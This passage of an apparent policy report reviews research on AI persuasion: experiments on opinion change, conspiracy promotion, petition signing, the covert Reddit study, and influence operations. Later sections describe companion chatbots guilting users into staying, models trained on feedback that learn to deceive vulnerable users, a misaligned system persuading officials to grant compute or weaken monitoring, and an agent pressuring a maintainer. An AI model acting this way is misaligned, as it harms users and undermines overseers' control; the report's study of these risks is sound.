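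The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. A one-off message can be tailored only if the writer knows something about the reader beforehand. In conversation, people say what they think and any model can respond to it, so personal data adds less. Salvi and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with human debaters, while the *Science* study compared models with and without personal data. The *Science* study was much larger, so it could measure a small effect precisely. But it didn't use personality profiles, which might work better than age or political party.

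The Code lists personalised targeting as one of three means of manipulation, which gives it more prominence than these results support. An effect of half a point could still decide a close election if a campaign reached enough voters.

### More claims, fewer of them true

The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was the number of checkable factual claims it made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions and 75% among models that companies had trained themselves.

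Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as models became more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. They estimate that combining the most effective methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations would be inaccurate.

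The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product, perhaps because a model that must produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

### Whether persuasion needs a frontier model

The scaling results fit poorly with the EU's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that the reward model raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as GPT-4o of August 2024. Llama's training used about 7.5 × 10²³ floating-point operations, roughly a thirteenth of the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Anyone can download such a model and run it where no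 company monitors its use.

However, the small model used a large one as its reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. A propagandist would need similar data and another capable model to do the scoring. The best commercial model was also still more persuasive, at 11.8 points.

The researchers predict that using 100 times more computation than the frontier models of May 2025 would add only 3.2 points to an effect of 10.6 points. Model size alone is therefore a weak reason to treat persuasion as a frontier risk. Developers' training methods are a somewhat better reason, because they produced the most persuasive model in the study. That model was an update to GPT-4o rather than a larger successor, so a company that tests for manipulation only when it trains a bigger model would miss a change like this.

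### Voters in three countries

People might defend their choice of candidate more firmly than their opinions on policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, as described in Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to stay respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences.

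Conversations with the models shifted candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the models worked particularly well on voters who supported the other candidate, and that about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later.

Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be truthful. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods without anyone in it deciding to lie. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This disclosure evidently did not make them immune, but the experiment does not show how much more a disguised chatbot would have persuaded them.

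### Against human persuaders

Studies comparing the persuasiveness of AI and people conflict, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. Many of these comparisons are also flawed because the human persuaders had little reason to try hard.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for success. Participants took a ten-question quiz for money while Claude or a human persuader urged them towards an answer that might be right or wrong. They chose the recommended answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with humans. When the recommended answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right, compared with 55.1% for people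 Claude was trying to mislead.

Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. People also followed Claude less after a question on which they had stayed confident it was wrong. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than the human partners at misleading people but not significantly better overall.

In June 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm trailed the models by 5.9 points.

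The same firm had raised money for Save the Children, so the researchers had its canvassers compete with Claude Opus 4.6 for donations to that charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than a comparison group, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more than the comparison group.

Speed seems to explain most of the advantage on political issues. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Coaching the debaters on the model that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Human persuaders might do better face to face, or with people who already know and trust them.

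In these experiments, an unrestricted model made about 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, which is too many for most people to check. This makes AI persuasion harder to classify as rational, even when it consists of facts and evidence. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up, and true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These results don't prove manipulation, since people rarely check what human campaigners tell them either, but they do mean that a model can overwhelm someone's judgement with arguments that each look reasonable.

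### How long the change lasts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) provided early evidence that AI can change minds lastingly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, they had GPT-4 argue with people about conspiracy theories and found that belief was still lower two months later.

Effects on political opinions seem to fade more. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

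A change of 1.9 points most of a year after one 14-minute chat is surprisingly durable, but it is small enough that a single conversation in spring would rarely decide a vote in autumn. The decay offers much less protection in the last week of a campaign, when the effect only has to last until polling day.

### Planting false beliefs

The same method can also lead people to believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale for four of the model versions, and the share of each version's claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

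| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

On average, arguing against a theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it, although it more often produced very large changes in belief. Claude raised belief the most while making far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok, which again suggests that persuasion does not depend on the number of false claims. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it.

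When the researchers added a simple safeguard, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points and remained about as able to reduce belief. In about 15% of conversations it did not argue for the theory. In the rest, it could still mislead people in a way that a filter checking claims one at a time would not catch, by selecting true facts and leaving out context, much like the party chatbot that mentions the new homes but not the closed libraries.

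Corrections also worked in the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But they received this correction immediately, from a model that had access to exactly what the first one had told them. The target of a covert campaign would be unlikely to get such a prompt and specific correction.

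### From opinions to actions

One objection to all these experiments is that participants are paid to listen and may never act on their new opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second concern. Models tried to persuade 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation.

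Conversations with AI can lead people to act, at least when acting is easy. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In a study for Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues found a smaller effect on petition signing, but their comparison group had read one-sided arguments.

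The model versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Using facts about the issue changed opinions most and increased signing least, though still by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased mainly among existing supporters. A campaign could therefore use AI to mobilise its supporters while changing few minds, and a test that measured only opinion would miss most of the effect. It is doubtful whether such mobilisation counts as distortion, since it may leave people's ability to reason intact.

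Behaviour can also change less than belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Models that argued against a theory greatly reduced people's willingness to share posts in favour of it. Models that argued for a theory increased that willingness by at most about nine points, even when they raised private belief by 20 points or more. People may be more careful about what they say in public, which would slow the spread of an implanted belief.

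Signing a petition takes little effort, and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs little money. Neither result shows that a model could get someone to change their vote, refuse a vaccine or hand over their savings. Researchers also do not yet know whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or, as in Liu and colleagues' quiz, teach people to discount what the model says. Participants in the petition experiments were also paid for their attention, which a real campaign would have to win.

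## What happens outside experiments

To influence a population, a campaign must reach people, hold their attention, change their views, make the change last and overcome opposing messages. It loses people at every step, so a large effect in an experiment can become a small one in a population.

### From a persuasive model to a changed population

Suppose a campaign advertises a chatbot to 1,000,000 voters and 1% of them (10,000 people) talk to it. If the conversation changes the choice of 3 in every 100, the campaign gains 300 votes. If a third of that change lasts until polling day, 100 votes remain, and opposing messages may win some back. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the remaining votes to 200, while getting 20% of voters to talk to the original chatbot would raise them to 2,000.

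In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised a chatbot through Meta and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages, so the 1% figure is realistic.

In one of the researchers' survey experiments, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher was about as persuasive. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be human or said it was an AI, which suggests that labelling chatbots offers little protection in short conversations.

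Chen and colleagues estimate that each vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that the chatbot would work as well in a real campaign as in the survey, while advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones in this study, but a campaign would still have to get people to talk to them.

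An assistant that people already use doesn't have this problem. If it has 100 million users and shifts the choices of 0.1% of them in the same direction, it changes 100,000 people's choices. The lasting effect per user is a tenth of the campaign's per conversation (0.1% against 1%), but the total is a thousand times larger. Even a study with as many participants as the one in *Science* (76,977) would be too small to detect such a shift reliably.

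This example is hypothetical and assumes that the shift lasts and that rival assistants do not cancel it out. It would fit the Code's definition well if a company or government tilted the assistant deliberately, but an accidental tilt might not count as "strategic".

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They ran more than 30 AI-powered accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and they award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind.

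The researchers describe their method in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had inferred these from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
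- In the community condition, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies.

The system generated 16 replies to each post, and a model acting as judge picked the best through a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

The personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time and the generic ones 17%, so personal data again added little. The community replies earned them 9% of the time, and human commenters 3%.

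The comparison with humans is less reliable than it looks from these figures. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, discarding those that later disappeared from the forum. If people who were unconvinced deleted their posts more often, the AI's success rate would look too high. The researchers also took the human rate from ordinary comments, many of which probably took less effort than the best of 16 drafts. A delta is a public acknowledgement of a changed view, given on a forum where people ask for counterarguments, and it does not show that the change lasted.

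The accounts also used false identities. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum's moderators list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the accounts' comments, which the moderators had released, and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. They also found that 67% involved identity in some way, but this figure is less informative because it includes comments that merely mention groups such as teenagers or American tourists.

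Because of these invented biographies, we cannot tell rational persuasion from manipulation in the results. Some people may have awarded a delta for a good argument, and others because they trusted a supposed survivor's testimony. The false identities are still a clear process harm and fit the Code's definition of deception, but the accounts commented on only about 1,500 discussion threads, and the people who started those threads are hardly a large population.

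In April 2024, before the study, the university's ethics committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow Reddit's rules. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that such advice is not binding. The researchers went ahead on a forum that bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators say the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The university says the lead researcher had left before the study began and that the researchers are responsible for it.

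The researchers informed the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in April. After the moderators complained, the ethics committee formally warned the principal investigator, but the university considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Outside experts were harsher. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

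Reddit made formal legal demands, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The results exist only in a draft that the researchers wrote before the experiment ended and that no journal has reviewed.

### What AI adds to influence operations

Much of the evidence on real influence operations comes from AI companies that catch people misusing their models. OpenAI has published reports on such cases since 2024. It rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of their spread and impact.

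OpenAI's first report, in May 2024, covered five campaigns, none of which rated above 2, according to SC Media's *OpenAI report reveals threat actors using ChatGPT in influence operations*. One Russian group posted a Telegram comment that was ChatGPT's refusal to pose as a 57-year-old man named Ethan Goldstein.

Operators have since become more careful, but they still use AI largely for routine work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to write code for automating logins on several social media platforms and to polish reports on their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use more than one AI model. A single developer may therefore see only part of a campaign, and it cannot see what operators do with models they have downloaded.

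AI can also increase propagandists' output. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after its operators adopted AI. They examined nearly 23,000 articles, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The site doubled its output, and its articles remained as persuasive as before. This saves the propagandists work, but does not necessarily double their readership.

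In a campaign linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram brand, an operator generated seven posts from one prompt, and six accounts on X published them. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* reports that one post had more than 150,000 views and another had 57. The accounts ranged from 827 to over 600,000 followers, so account size probably affected views much more than wording did.

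In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a fake Israeli think tank run from Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from real academics. The operators used ChatGPT for posts directing people to the site. Few people saw the posts, and OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*.

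The most successful campaign OpenAI has disrupted relied mainly on people. In October 2026, the company reported that Russian operators had run a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. It was the first campaign OpenAI placed in Category 5, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

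The operators also said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. After a Polish news report on one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

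An Iranian operation exposed at the same time used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. It also produced batches of political comments, which attracted little engagement. Both operations reached people through schools or established media instead of trying to build an audience with fake accounts.

Operators' own claims of success are unreliable. CNA reports that the Russians asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for. The Iranians' internal reports appeared to inflate their results, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. OpenAI's evidence may instead understate the success of influence operations, because the company can only report campaigns it has detected, and the most skilful may escape detection. These operations are still the clearest case under the Code,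 because they combine a strategy, deception and a large target population. The Code concerns what a model could enable, so a campaign that fails to find an audience can still be evidence of risk.

### Whether more propaganda matters

The misinformation researchers Simon, Altay and Mercier and the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will make much difference to misinformation. They argue that people who want false stories can already find plenty, and that others rarely see them unless somebody with a large audience passes them on. Campaign messages also usually have small effects on the people they reach. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in US general elections.

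Daepp and eight co-authors (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants in Taiwan and India. They concluded that deception was neither the main reason propagandists used AI nor the main way their use of it had an impact. They think the term "deepfakes" has too much influence on what defenders prepare for.

The sceptics are probably right about articles and social media posts, which were already cheap to produce before AI. Their argument is weaker for conversations, because no campaign could previously afford a long, individual discussion with every voter. It also does not apply to a popular assistant, which already reaches many people who want to use it.

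Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of another way around the limits. Groups of AI agents could work together to control many fake personas that imitate how people behave in communities. Such a group could distribute its own messages, and no single persona would need to be especially persuasive. One might make a claim in a local forum, others might agree with it over several weeks, and real members might then repeat what looks like a common opinion.

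The Reddit experiment offers some support for this. The Zurich researchers say no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. But Reddit had removed around 20 of the accounts for breaking its terms of service before the moderators went public, so avoiding detection for long may be harder than fooling individual readers. The accounts also worked separately, so the experiment did not test coordination.

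Schroeder and colleagues say the ultimate impact of malicious AI swarms is not predetermined. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which studies Mali and Ethiopia, calls them a plausible near-future development whose full capabilities are still emerging. It recommends that researchers look for observable signs, such as accounts that persist, adapt and divide tasks among themselves. So far, the warning is based more on what AI agents could do than on measured effects.

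### Chatbots that manipulate their own users

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person directs the model to manipulate others. But a chatbot can also manipulate people when nobody has told it to, if its developer rewards it for keeping them engaged or pleased.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines apps that offer a simulated friend or partner. The researchers used GPT-4o to play users who chatted with companions on apps such as PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai and then said goodbye. They sorted the manipulative replies into six types, including replies that imply the user is hurting the chatbot by leaving and questions that pressure the user to respond.

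These replies use guilt and social obligation to delay users who have already decided to leave, so they are manipulative by most definitions even though nothing is hidden. Tests with simulated users show which tactics the apps use, but not how many real people stay because of them. A few extra minutes of chat are a small harm, but repeated appeals could do more harm to someone who is lonely or dependent on the app.

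Training for user approval can produce more selective manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to earn positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive vulnerable users. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

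Such behaviour would be difficult to find in a test like Google DeepMind's. If 2% of its 421 chatbot participants were vulnerable, the test would include about eight vulnerable people, too few to change the average much. At the same rate, an assistant with 100 million users would reach two million. Williams and Carroll used simulated users, however, and commercial developers combine user feedback with other training, so the experiment shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is.

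It is uncertain whether the Code covers these cases. A popular companion app can affect a large population, and keeping people in a conversation against their wishes distorts behaviour. The distortion is also strategic if the company designed the replies to increase use, but this is less clear if they emerged from training. Coverage also depends on the model, because the Code applies to providers of the most capable models and a companion app may run on a smaller one.

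### Winning over a few key people

Some AI safety researchers worry that a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might need people to give it things it could not take for itself, such as more computing power, wider access or weaker monitoring. A few engineers, executives or officials can grant these things, and persuading one of them could be enough. The system could advise that person for months, learn what they want and fear, and present requests that serve its own goal as useful recommendations.

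Persuasion experiments only weakly support this argument, because getting a particular official to make an unusual decision with serious downsides is much harder than shifting an average opinion by ten points. Decision-makers also have colleagues, expert advisers and rules that require a second person's approval. The argument also depends on the system keeping a hidden goal over a long period, and on persuasion being easier than another route, such as stealing a password.

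These protections weaken if the colleagues and advisers rely on the same system. The system could also approach many people and succeed if only one agrees, so a low average success rate is not very reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer.

The Code's reference to "high-stakes decision-makers" covers a minister or the head of an AI company. It might also cover a software maintainer who approves changes to code that banks or hospitals depend on, though this is less obvious. The Code lists loss of control as a separate risk, so a signatory could assess the manipulation of a maintainer under that heading and leave it out of its manipulation tests.
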